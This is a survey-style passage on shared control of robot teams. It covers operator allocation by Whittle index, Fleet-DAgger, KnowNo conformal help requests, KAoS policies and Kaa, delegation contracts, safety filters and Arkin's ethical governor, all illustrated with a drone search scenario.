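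In principle, dynamic programming can find the best allocation, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states: normal or stuck at each waypoint, plus finished. Four such robots have about 50,000 joint states, and 25 have more than 10²⁹.

Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by treating the problem as a restless bandit. A bandit problem is a choice among several options with uncertain payoffs, and it is "restless" when the options change even when they aren't chosen. Each robot is given a hypothetical penalty for every step of an operator's time it uses. The robot's Whittle index is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. Software calculates the index separately for each state of each robot, then assigns the available operators to the robots with the highest positive indices.

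A simplified case shows what the index measures. Suppose being stuck costs c per step, an operator has a chance p of freeing the robot in each step, and the robot costs nothing once free. Costs one step later count for a fraction γ of their present value. Leaving the robot stuck forever costs c / (1 − γ). Helping for one step at price λ costs c + λ, with a chance of 1 − p that the robot is still stuck afterwards. The two are equal when

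c + λ + γ(1 − p) × c / (1 − γ) = c / (1 − γ)

so λ = γpc / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the index is 99pc, where p is the chance of rescue and c is the robot's cost per step. A robot that costs 4 per step and has a 0.5 chance of rescue has an index of 198, and one that costs 2 and has a 0.9 chance has an index of about 178. The operator should therefore go to the first robot, although the second would probably be quicker to free. If the costs were equal, the operator should start with the robot that is quickest to free, which is the shortest-job-first rule.

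The index policy isn't always optimal, so Dahiya and colleagues compared it with the optimum in simulations small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators. It stayed within about 13 per cent of the optimum. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, it beat three simpler policies. The worst of these helped only robots that were already stuck, which suggests that operators who wait for a robot to report a fault can act too late.

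Once the indices were available, assigning three operators among nine robots took about two microseconds, compared with 62 seconds for a policy that looked two steps ahead.

The method requires indexability, meaning that as the penalty for giving help rises, the set of states in which a robot is best left alone never shrinks. Indexability held in at least 940 of 1,000 random problems at each discount factor tested. The assumptions about the robots are harder to satisfy. The software has to know each robot's chances of success and failure, with and without help, and the robots must not affect one another. In the hillside search they do affect one another, because freeing aircraft 3 matters less if aircraft 4 has already taken over its sector.

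### When an intervention also trains the fleet

If the robots are still learning, helping one can reduce future requests from all of them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets in which every robot runs the same learned control policy. When a person takes over a robot, the software records what the person does and uses it to retrain the shared policy. Several warehouse and robotaxi companies already use this general kind of remote human help.

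Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the highest-scoring robots. A supervisor must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

The method that Hoque and colleagues propose has three grounds for help, in this order:

1. The robot has stopped in a state from which only a person can reset it.
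2. The robot is uncertain what to do. In tasks with continuous movements, the software trains several neural networks on different subsets of the data and measures how much their outputs disagree.
3. The robot is at risk. A separate network estimates the probability that it will soon need a reset.

The order changes at the start of training. Supervisors leave stopped robots idle and teach the others, because a robot that has barely learned its task would probably fail again after a reset.

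To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues divide the fleet's total reward by the human time spent, and scale the result for the numbers of people and robots. They simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on two kinds of walking and on turning a cube in a robotic hand. The proposed method completed the most tasks throughout, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. But it needed more resets than the other methods on the hand task.

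The supervisors in these simulations were trained algorithms. In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms pushing cubes, with 250 pushes per arm in each of three runs. The proposed method was again ahead, but only slightly. One reason was that people sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. This made the policy uncertain about which push to make, even though either would have worked and it needed no help.

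The model also assumes that supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. The attention experiments give good reason to doubt this.

### Calibrated requests from language-model planners

Better ranking of requests cannot make up for robots that ask too often. Robots that plan with a large language model have particular difficulty deciding when to ask, because such models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses the model's past errors to set the threshold for asking.

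KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one. It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a confidence score.
2. Beforehand, people label the correct action in a calibration set of 400 example tasks. The error score for each task is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action.
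3. The software sorts the error scores and picks a cut-off. For a target success rate of 85 per cent, the basic formula picks the 341st smallest of the 400, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
4. In a new task, every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off goes into the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.7, for example, every option with a confidence of at least 0.3 enters the set. An aircraft will ask an operator if its planner gives 0.55 to the gully and 0.35 to the ridge, because both enter the set. If its planner gives 0.85 to the gully, the aircraft will go there without asking.

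For a task with several steps, KnowNo uses the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, so the allowed error does not add up from step to step over a long mission.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. New tasks must come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the text given to the model must describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. The person must also answer correctly, an assumption RIAACT does not make.

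Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75 per cent, KnowNo succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a planner that never asked for help. But KnowNo asked for help in 58 per cent of steps and 92 per cent of trials. A simpler threshold rule with the same planning success asked in 72 per cent of steps.

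This is a heavy load for a shared operator. If each robot took one such step a minute and each answer took 20 seconds, one operator could keep up with five robots but not six. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the language model dates from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems.

Later work tries to cut the number of requests without weakening the guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changes how the language model is fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability, and CoFineLLM adds a penalty when the prediction set contains a wrong action as well as the correct one. The penalty does not apply when the correct action is missing, so the model learns to predict the correct action before it learns to narrow the set.

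Wang and colleagues tested this with one simulated robot in a small grid world:

| Target success rate | Steps with a request, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a request, CoFineLLM | Missions without any request, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions without any request, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
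| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The benefit almost disappears at the strictest target, where it would be most useful. Even so, a reduction of three percentage points can help a busy operator a lot. If 20 robots each take one step a minute and the operator needs 20 seconds to answer a request, cutting the request rate from 12.7 to 9.7 per cent would reduce the average time to clear a request from about 2.2 minutes to just under one.

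CoFineLLM also met the 95 per cent target across 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts. The theory does not guarantee this result, because those missions came from a different distribution than the calibration tasks.

Other successors extend calibrated choice to robots that plan from images. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model that checks the actions a robot's control policy proposes. *CPNav* (2026) uses it to choose navigation actions for a robot looking for an object in an unfamiliar place.

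A guarantee for each robot is weaker than a guarantee for the team. If 20 robots each have a 95 per cent chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 36 per cent. The failures may not be independent, since fog can affect every robot on the same hillside.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that conformal prediction's central assumption, that the order of the examples doesn't matter, is less plausible when decisions come in sequence. It also recommends calibrating decisions separately when some failures would do more harm than others. A team might accept more errors in choosing which sector to search next than in deciding whether to fly near a power line.

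KnowNo and CoFineLLM also set the threshold for asking in advance, regardless of how many requests are waiting. A robot facing the same doubtful choice therefore asks for help whether the operator is free or five minutes behind. Raising the threshold when the queue is long would reduce the operator's workload, but the original guarantee would no longer apply.

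## Policies and negotiation protocols that settle who may decide

A robot needs permission to act alone, wait for an answer or take a decision back. Designers often build this permission into the robot's code, where it is hard to change during a mission. They can instead write it as a policy, an explicit rule that people can add, change or remove while the robots are working. (In Fleet-DAgger, "policy" means a learned mapping from situations to actions.) A negotiation protocol lets people and robots settle who will do what by exchanging offers, refusals and questions.

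### What a robot can, may and must do

*An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes autonomy along two dimensions, self-sufficiency (what an agent can do) and self-directedness (what it may and must do).

An agent's abilities depend on its knowledge and skills and on the resources it can draw on, such as battery charge. Policies set its permissions and obligations. An action is available to an agent if the situation makes it possible and the policies permit it. Some available actions require two agents to work together.

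Suppose neither of two aircraft can search a ridge. Aircraft 4 has enough charge but may not leave its sector, while aircraft 2 may go anywhere but has only four minutes of charge left. The operator can quickly edit a rule to let aircraft 4 go, and can quickly reverse the edit. No edit will help aircraft 2, which needs a fresh battery. Its permission may even do harm by letting it start a flight it cannot finish. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent's permissions should not extend beyond what it can probably achieve.

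The two dimensions also affect each other. If aircraft 4 must hover as a radio relay, it can no longer search, although its permissions have not changed. Jung and colleagues list four ways to widen what an agent can achieve: removing an obstacle in its surroundings, granting it more permissions, giving it outside help, or waiving some of its obligations.

### How KAoS represents and enforces policies

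KAoS is a set of software services for writing and enforcing policies, which researchers now at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida began developing in the mid-1990s. It has four types of policy:

- A positive authorisation permits an action.
- A negative authorisation forbids an action.
- A positive obligation requires an action when a trigger occurs.
- A negative obligation waives such a requirement. It means "you need not", which is weaker than "you must not".

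Each policy also needs a precise description of the actions it controls. KAoS takes this description from an ontology written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). The ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things in the system and the relations between them. In 2004 the core ontology had more than 100 classes, including people, software agents, groups, places and types of action. Designers add classes for their own application, such as "search aircraft" or "low flight".

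To write a policy, an administrator chooses an actor, then an action, and then any restrictions on that action, such as its place or time. At each step, a graphical tool offers only the choices that the ontology allows. KAoS stores the policy with a priority number, a time stamp and the place where it will be enforced. Because the ontology's classes form a hierarchy, a logic engine can infer that a rule about flying also covers a descent to take a photograph. A rule for all search aircraft likewise covers one that joins halfway through the mission.

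KAoS then compares the new policy with the existing ones. It reports a conflict if two policies control some of the same actions and one permits what the other forbids, requires what the other waives, or requires what the other forbids. In the 2004 version, a higher priority number and a more recent update both raised a policy's precedence. If these did not resolve the conflict, the administrator had to choose.

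Software outside the robot's own code enforces the policies. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues argue in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that a faulty or malicious agent therefore cannot exempt itself, and that people can restrict a poorly performing agent without reprogramming it. This assumes that every relevant action passes through the enforcement software and that the ontology describes it correctly. For example, if the map omits a new road, a rule about flying over roads will not apply there.

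An agent can also query KAoS before it acts to find out whether an action is permitted, which obligations would follow, or what it would have to change to comply. On a 1.2 GHz Pentium III, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds, and a query took a few milliseconds. Filters and ethical governors apply a similar check to an operator's commands, and may alter or refuse them.

External enforcement would suit robots that plan with a language model, because it does not depend on the planner's confidence. KnowNo makes a robot ask for help when its planner is unsure, but the robot will still act on a plan that is confidently wrong. A policy against low flight over a road would block such a flight whether or not the planner is confident. But some component must first translate the model's free-form plan into the ontology's classes of action, and a mistake in translation could allow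 a forbidden action.

### Three policies for four search drones

The team on the hillside might begin with these policies:

1. No aircraft may fly below 60 metres over the road.
2. An aircraft that detects a possible person must descend to 30 metres and photograph the spot.
3. If an aircraft abandons its sector and the operator has not reassigned it within two minutes, any other aircraft may take it over.

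Policy 1 is a negative authorisation, policy 2 a positive obligation and policy 3 a positive authorisation. Policies 1 and 2 conflict when an aircraft detects a possible person on the road, because it must descend to a height at which it may not fly. KAoS can find this overlap when the administrator enters the second policy, before any aircraft takes off. The administrator then has four options:

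- **Remove a policy.** Without policy 1, aircraft may fly low over traffic. Without policy 2, nobody gets close photographs anywhere.
- **Change a priority.** If policy 1 ranks higher, aircraft stay above 60 metres over the road and descend elsewhere.
- **Harmonise the policies.** KAoS rewrites one of them so that they no longer overlap. If D is the set of descents that policy 2 requires and R is the set of flights over the road, the new policy 2 requires only D minus R.
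- **Split a policy.** Policy 2 becomes one rule for the road and another for everywhere else, each with its own priority. Jung and colleagues were still developing this option in 2004.

Harmonising is probably best here, because the new policy 2 states the exception explicitly: "An aircraft that detects a possible person away from the road must descend to 30 metres and photograph the spot." But the policies now require nothing of an aircraft that detects someone on the road. The administrator should add a fourth policy requiring that aircraft to take a photograph from 60 metres and alert the operator.

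KAoS checks policies for contradictions, so it would not have detected the gap that this fourth policy fills. Jung and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one policy bars the agents in a group from communicating with each other and another bars them from communicating with anyone outside. The two policies do not conflict, but together they prevent the agents from communicating at all. Jung and colleagues hoped that later versions of KAoS would flag such cases.

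Policy 3 expresses the strategy H(2)A as a permission. The human has two minutes to decide, after which the aircraft may decide for themselves. The permission matters only if the aircraft are otherwise barred from changing sectors. It doesn't require any of them to move, so all three remaining aircraft could stay where they are without breaking a rule. Requiring every aircraft to move would send all three to the same area. A better version would place the obligation only on the nearest aircraft with enough charge.

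### Letting software change the rules

People cannot foresee every situation in which a policy will do harm, and the person with authority to change it may be out of contact. Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy) is a component that can change policies during a mission. Bradshaw and colleagues intended it mainly for cases where the current policies are likely to lead to failure or poor performance and no competent, authorised person is available.

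Kaa uses an influence diagram, a graph that connects a decision to the uncertain events and payoffs that affect it. The software calculates the expected utility of each option, including granting or withdrawing permissions, adding or waiving obligations, acquiring a new capability, and changing the situation so that new actions become possible. If one of them is better than leaving things as they are, Kaa carries it out.

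Suppose aircraft 4 detects a shape on the road while the operator's radio link is down. From 60 metres, its camera cannot show whether the shape is a person. The diagram has one decision (keep or lift the height limit), one uncertain event (whether the shape is a person) and a payoff for each combination. With invented numbers, let the chance of a person be 0.2, the value of identifying one 100 points, and the cost of the risk to traffic 10 points:

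expected utility of lifting the limit = 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

Keeping the limit scores zero, so Kaa would lift it. If the risk to traffic subtracted 25 points instead, lifting the limit would score −5 and Kaa would keep it. The decision depends on how the designers weigh a missing walker against a passing driver, which they have to settle before the mission.

This is system-set autonomy, so an operator who regains the radio link may not know that the height limit no longer applies. KAoS partly guards against this by treating policy changes as actions that other policies can control. An administrator could therefore forbid Kaa to change the height limit or require it to report every change.

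The group demonstrated Kaa in research for the US Office of Naval Research on improving naval de-mining by helping people and robots interact more effectively. The demonstration can prove that software can choose and make a policy change within a human-robot team. It cannot establish how often the software would choose badly in situations its designers had not prepared for. Establishing that the team cleared mines faster or more safely than it would have under fixed policies would require a comparison.

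### Delegation as an accepted contract

An authority usually sets KAoS policies, although Bradshaw and colleagues also allow agents to bind themselves by agreement. At Linköping University in Sweden, the whole design is based on agreement. In *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013) treat each assignment as a contract between a delegator and a contractor, either of which can be a person or an uncrewed aircraft.

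A task has three parts:

τ = ⟨α, φ, constraints⟩

Here α is a plan, φ is the goal and the constraints limit, for example, time, place and resources. Doherty and colleagues model the delegation of the task τ as a speech act, an utterance that changes the relationship between the parties, as a promise does. For the act to succeed, the delegator must have the goal φ and believe that the contractor can do the task and that the delegator depends on the contractor to do it. The contractor must also believe that it can do the task. Afterwards, the contractor has adopted the goal and committed to the task, and both parties know this.

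The delegator sends out a call for proposals. Each potential contractor uses its own planners and constraint solvers to check whether it can meet the constraints. It then replies with a concrete proposal or a refusal, and must refuse if it finds it cannot do the task. The delegator accepts or rejects each proposal.

The aircraft should make the check because the operator may not know exactly how fast each one can fly or what it has already agreed to do. Suppose the operator asks aircraft 4 to search the abandoned half-sector by 15:30, but the aircraft's planner finds that it cannot finish before 15:40. Aircraft 4 has to refuse, so the operator learns about the problem immediately instead of at 15:30 and can extend the deadline. Unless the contract forbids further delegation, aircraft 4 can instead accept the original deadline by arranging for aircraft 2 to search part of the ground, but aircraft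 4 remains responsible for the whole task.

The contents of a contract also determine the contractor's autonomy. An aircraft has little choice if the contract fixes a sequence of actions with many constraints, and much more if it specifies a goal and leaves the plan empty. If the aircraft finds that it cannot finish within the agreed limits, it must get a new agreement rather than widen them itself. Kaa, by contrast, can change an agent's permissions because nobody is available to agree.

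The logic ensures that both parties understand the commitment, but the contractor promises only to the best of its knowledge, so a change in the wind can still make the promise impossible to keep. Linköping University's *Delegation-Based Collaboration* describes tests of a first version in emergency-service scenarios with one operator and several aircraft. The researchers tested the complete system in simulation but only parts of it in real flights. Doherty and colleagues later reported a working prototype on several of their research aircraft.

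### A robot that questions its operator

Terrence Fong's *Collaborative Control* (1999) proposes a less formal approach, in which the robot works as a peer and makes requests of the human. The robot treats the human as a limited and imprecise source of information, much like a noisy sensor. It might ask whether it can drive through a gap or how warm it may safely get.

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight volunteers each use a handheld computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory, in sessions of about an hour. The researchers fed the robot false temperature readings to prompt some of its questions, and used a hidden remote emergency stop to cause motor stalls. They interviewed the volunteers during the sessions.

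The questions helped novices understand what was wrong with the robot. Experts found the dialogue useful for keeping track of the system but grew tired of answering. One volunteer who was trying to drive through a narrow passage received three questions in quick succession and began to ignore them, until the robot would not move without an answer. Others did not notice the small flashing light that announced a question, and some questions expired before anyone saw them. The robot also repeated its question about low battery power because the voltage fluctuated as it drove.

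People's answers also changed. When the robot asked for a new temperature limit, one volunteer set it "really high so I won't be bothered again", while another raised it only slightly and expected the robot to ask again. In the transfer-of-control models described earlier, the quality of a human decision does not depend on how often the robot has asked before. These reactions suggest that frequent questions can make answers careless as well as slow.

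Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and does not guarantee that dialogue always helps. They suggest comparing collaborative control with direct control and measuring the operator's workload. The study paired each person with one robot, so it cannot show how people would cope with questions from four robots.

Unlike operator-initiated delegation, both designs let the robot start the exchange. Under the Linköping scheme, aircraft 3 can offer its unsearched ground to the others or hand a decision to the operator, and any of them can refuse. This makes the scheme mixed-initiative, despite its name. Under collaborative control, aircraft 3 can ask the operator what to do, but the operator may ignore the question. A question therefore gives the robot less influence than a contract does, unless the robot will not move until someone replies.

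### Does shifting autonomy miss the point?

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are an inadequate basis for designing complex human-machine teams, because the levels do not account well enough for how team members depend on one another. Bradshaw had helped develop KAoS and Kaa, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

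In the hillside search, the operator knows that a witness saw the walker on the ridge, while aircraft 4 has a clear view of the gully. Whichever of them chooses the next sector may do so without the other's information. Transferring the decision only changes which information may be missing, so a better design would get both pieces to whoever decides.

Johnson and colleagues developed this idea into a design method in *Coactive Design* (2014). Its three main requirements are that team members can see what matters about each other's state and intentions (observability), anticipate each other's actions (predictability), and influence those actions (directability). For aircraft 4, this might mean displaying its next planned sector, giving it a consistent rule for choosing sectors, and letting the operator drag the planned route towards the ridge.

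In their 2004 work on policies, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that teammates need to predict and direct one another and to share an understanding of the situation. They compared automation to a five-year-old's help with the dishes, where the adult does less washing but has to watch the child. They proposed policies to support coordination directly, such as requiring an agent to tell the whole team when a shared goal has been achieved or become impossible. The KAoS model also includes actions that agents can perform only together.

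This reply works for KAoS, whose policies can govern communication as well as independence. It is weaker for a ten-level scale or a simple hand-over strategy, because neither specifies what teammates need to know about each other. Even with KAoS, someone has to recognise the interdependence before writing a policy for it, and the coactive method is meant to help with that. An obligation to send a message also does not ensure that anyone reads it, as when Fong's volunteers missed the flashing light.

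Teams that pay attention to interdependence still need to settle who decides. A good display will reveal conflicting instructions sooner, but the aircraft needs a rule for which one to follow.

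## Control designs that alter or refuse an operator's command

An operator with full authority can still give a harmful command. Someone supervising four aircraft, for example, can easily send one towards a cliff while watching another's camera feed. A veto is a machine's refusal or alteration of a human's command. Vetoes differ in what the machine checks, and some checks require far more interpretation than others.

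| What the veto checks | What the machine needs to know | Command it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Its own speed, tilt and charge | A tilt so steep that the drone would lose height |
| Collisions and boundaries | Its position, and where the obstacles and edges are | Flight out of the search area |
| Rules about a task | What the plan involves and who or what is nearby | A landing beside a group of walkers |
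| Legal and ethical constraints | Who is present, what the action is for and what harm it may do | An attack near a hospital |

Airliner envelope protection checks physical limits such as tilt, which a sensor can measure directly, and automatic ground-collision avoidance checks for an impending collision. A legal or ethical veto depends on facts that no sensor measures, such as whether a person is a civilian. It therefore relies on a classification that may be wrong even if the veto's logic is sound.

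Vetoes also differ in whether the operator can override them. The operator cannot override a hard limit, but can override a soft one by pushing harder on the stick or confirming the command. A warning leaves the command unchanged. If the missing walker were lying five metres outside the permitted search area, a hard limit would keep the drone away, while a soft limit would let the operator confirm and continue. A warning would also let the drone through, but it gives no protection when the operator is looking elsewhere. Hard limits suit rules with no legitimate exceptions, provided that the machine's information is at least as good as the operator's.

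### Switching to a backup controller

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands while the system is running and replacing the unsafe ones. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a Simplex filter that predicts the system's next state under the requested command. The filter passes the command through unaltered if that state is safe and otherwise substitutes the backup controller's command. The safety argument depends on the backup controller and the switch, so the primary controller can be a learned policy, a language-model planner or a person with a joystick.

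"Safe" has to mean more than "still inside the boundary". A drone flying at 15 metres a second, one metre from the edge, will still be inside a twentieth of a second later, but it cannot stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out a version that looks further ahead:

1. Predict the state after one step of the requested command.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
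3. Accept the command only if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a state from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a hover inside the boundary.

If the filter rejects a command, the backup takes over immediately. The backup still has a safe path because the filter accepted the previous command only after finding one.

If the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 12 metres per second needs 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 metres to stop. The filter therefore does nothing until the boundary is about that close, then brakes as hard as it can. If the operator keeps pushing forward, the filter may accept a command as soon as there is room, so the drone can alternate between surging and braking.

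### Making the smallest change

A control-barrier filter can act earlier and change the command only as much as necessary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They combined safety conditions with performance goals in a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that the controller solves repeatedly in real time.

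Let h be a measure of the safety margin that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. In the form given in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter solves

minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and the gain α determines how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. If the system starts in the safe region, it stays there. The requested command can come from any source (*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, 2021), so the same filter works for a planner or a person.

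Take a drone hovering 20 metres from a boundary, with h as the distance and α as 0.5 per second. Flying towards the boundary at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the constraint becomes

v ≤ 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres a second

The operator commands 15 metres a second toward the boundary, and the filter cuts this to 10. A command of 8 would pass unchanged. If the operator also commanded 6 metres a second along the boundary, the filter would not change that component, because it doesn't reduce the distance to the boundary.

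The speed limit falls as the drone approaches the boundary, to 5 metres a second at 10 metres and 1 metre a second at 2 metres. A drone that starts 20 metres away and flies straight at the boundary at the limit is 20e^(−0.5t) metres from it after t seconds. The distance is 7.4 metres after two seconds and 13 centimetres after ten, and it never reaches zero.

This calculation assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. To follow the limit, a real drone must brake at α times its current speed, which is 5 metres per second squared at 10 metres a second. With a gain of 1, the filter would allow the full 15 metres a second until the drone was 15 metres away, and then require three times as much braking. If the motors can't brake that hard, no command satisfies both the safety rule and the motors' limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*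 (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that let designers of systems with linear dynamics check in advance where such a command exists, which gains are suitable and whether any gain would work.

The gain also affects how the filter feels to the operator. With a low gain, the filter starts slowing the drone from far away, while with a high gain it intervenes later and abruptly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reduces this choice to a single setting for a family of industrial filters that usually intervene only at the edge of the safe region.

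A safety filter that changes each command as little as possible can still produce a bad flight. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that settle at the wrong point, circle endlessly or drift away without limit. Suppose a round no-fly zone lies directly between a drone and its destination. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the zone. Here that is the whole command, so the drone stops at the edge and stays there safely until someone gives it a different route. The operator needs to see that the filter caused the stop, because a motor fault could look much the same.

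With several aircraft, the filters must also divide the task of avoiding collisions. Suppose two drones are flying head-on, 20 metres apart, and must stay at least 10 metres apart. The margin is 10 metres, so with a gain of 0.5 they may close at up to 5 metres a second. If each filter treats the other drone as hovering, it allows its own drone the full 5 metres a second, and the two can close at 10. Limiting each drone to half the allowed closing speed, 2.5 metres a second, solves the problem, provided that both filters use the same rule.

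### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech demonstrated an ethical governor, a component that blocks an armed robot's attack if it would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement. *Machine Ethics* describes Arkin's as the earliest proposal for a practical governor of this kind. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators. Unlike a joystick filter, it mainly checks actions that the robot's own software proposes, but an operator's command to attack is subject to the same constraints.

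Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, stored as a record containing a logical condition, a plain-language explanation, its legal or military origin and a flag showing whether it is active. One prohibition, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in the system across missions, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement are loaded for each mission.

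A proposed attack goes ahead only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation requires the attack.
5. The estimated damage is acceptable.

If the attack fails a constraint, the governor blocks it and reports which one, so that the robot or its commanders can replan. The fourth condition makes the test stricter than a list of prohibitions, because being permitted is not enough for an attack to go ahead.

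To estimate damage, the software starts with the most effective weapon and searches possible release positions. It discards any that would break a prohibition and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. It then compares the least harmful option with a table of acceptable damage. If the damage is too great, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. The table allows no collateral damage at the lowest of five levels of military necessity, low damage at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at the fifth, where only the prohibitions still limit the attack.

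The researchers tested the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and an occupied taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

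The simulation showed that the software could apply its rules as written, but the decision about the taxi came from the people who filled in the table. It did not test how often the governor would be wrong in combat, because the researchers assumed that targets were identified accurately and invented the weapon effects and damage thresholds.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the US defence department and that he didn't know whether it would use the design. He later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version for health care.

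### Who answers for an override?

The governor's prohibitions are soft limits, since a person can override them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that the robot should follow the laws of war strictly, whatever the consequences. Only a human may override a constraint, and only to respond to an imminent catastrophe, after the machine has warned that person of the consequences. If the robot could override its own rules, it would be unclear who was responsible for the result.

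The responsibility advisor is software that records who has accepted responsibility for what. Before a mission, the operator confirms that their training is up to date and covers any changes to the prohibitions. The operator then reads the justification for every obligation that could lead to an attack and accepts each one with a checkbox. The advisor also presents ethicists' judgements of similar past missions and requires a final authorisation. An operator who later overrides a constraint must also accept responsibility for doing so.

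The advisor would produce a clear record, but a ticked box is weak evidence of understanding. One of Fong's volunteers set a temperature limit very high just to stop a robot's questions, and an operator who must tick twenty boxes before take-off may be no more careful.

### Matthias's objection

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor is dangerously misleading because the people who design and operate an armed robot have a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, but an army may want to win more than it wants its weapons restrained. Matthias also argues that correcting deviations from an approved action leaves out conscience and dissent, and that the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

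He gave examples in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. One rule of engagement from the Kosovo conflict protected civilians and civilian objects. Another, as he reads it, made any aircraft in enemy airspace, including an airliner, a legitimate target. Officers write such rules in secret, and outsiders cannot inspect the code that implements them. He added that human soldiers have sometimes refused immoral orders, but a machine would carry them out.

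The airliner example is the easiest to answer. In Arkin's design, an obligation to attack cannot outweigh a prohibition, so the robot does not attack when the two conflict, provided that it recognises the airliner. On dissent, Arkin and colleagues insist that an armed robot should refuse an unethical order. But the robot can refuse only orders that its constraints forbid, and Matthias is worried about immoral orders that comply with the rules.

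The best reply is to claim only that the governor is a legal filter that stops some unlawful attacks, in addition to human judgement. It doesn't need a conscience to do that. This answers the complaint about the nature of morality but not the conflict of interest, because the army that wants the attack also controls the constraints. To address that conflict, Matthias proposes that independent third parties build the moral component and that the public be able to inspect it. The reply also fails if the governor makes commanders willing to remove the soldiers who might have refused. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres defend replacing soldiers, arguing that sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. The 2009 simulation falls far short of demonstrating that level of sophistication.

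### Refusing with a reason

Robots in ordinary settings also receive instructions that they should not follow. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting an instruction:

- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
- **Capacity:** the robot is physically able to do it.
- **Priority and timing:** the robot can do it now.
- **Social role:** the person's relationship to the robot obliges it to comply.
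- **Permissibility:** the action breaks no norm, such as a rule against causing harm.

The remedy for a refusal depends on the reason for it. If aircraft 4 refuses to search a sector because its battery is low, the operator needs another aircraft. If it refuses because the speaker is a bystander, someone with authority has to repeat the instruction. A contractor in the Linköping delegation scheme must also refuse a task it cannot do, but that rule covers only ability and timing.

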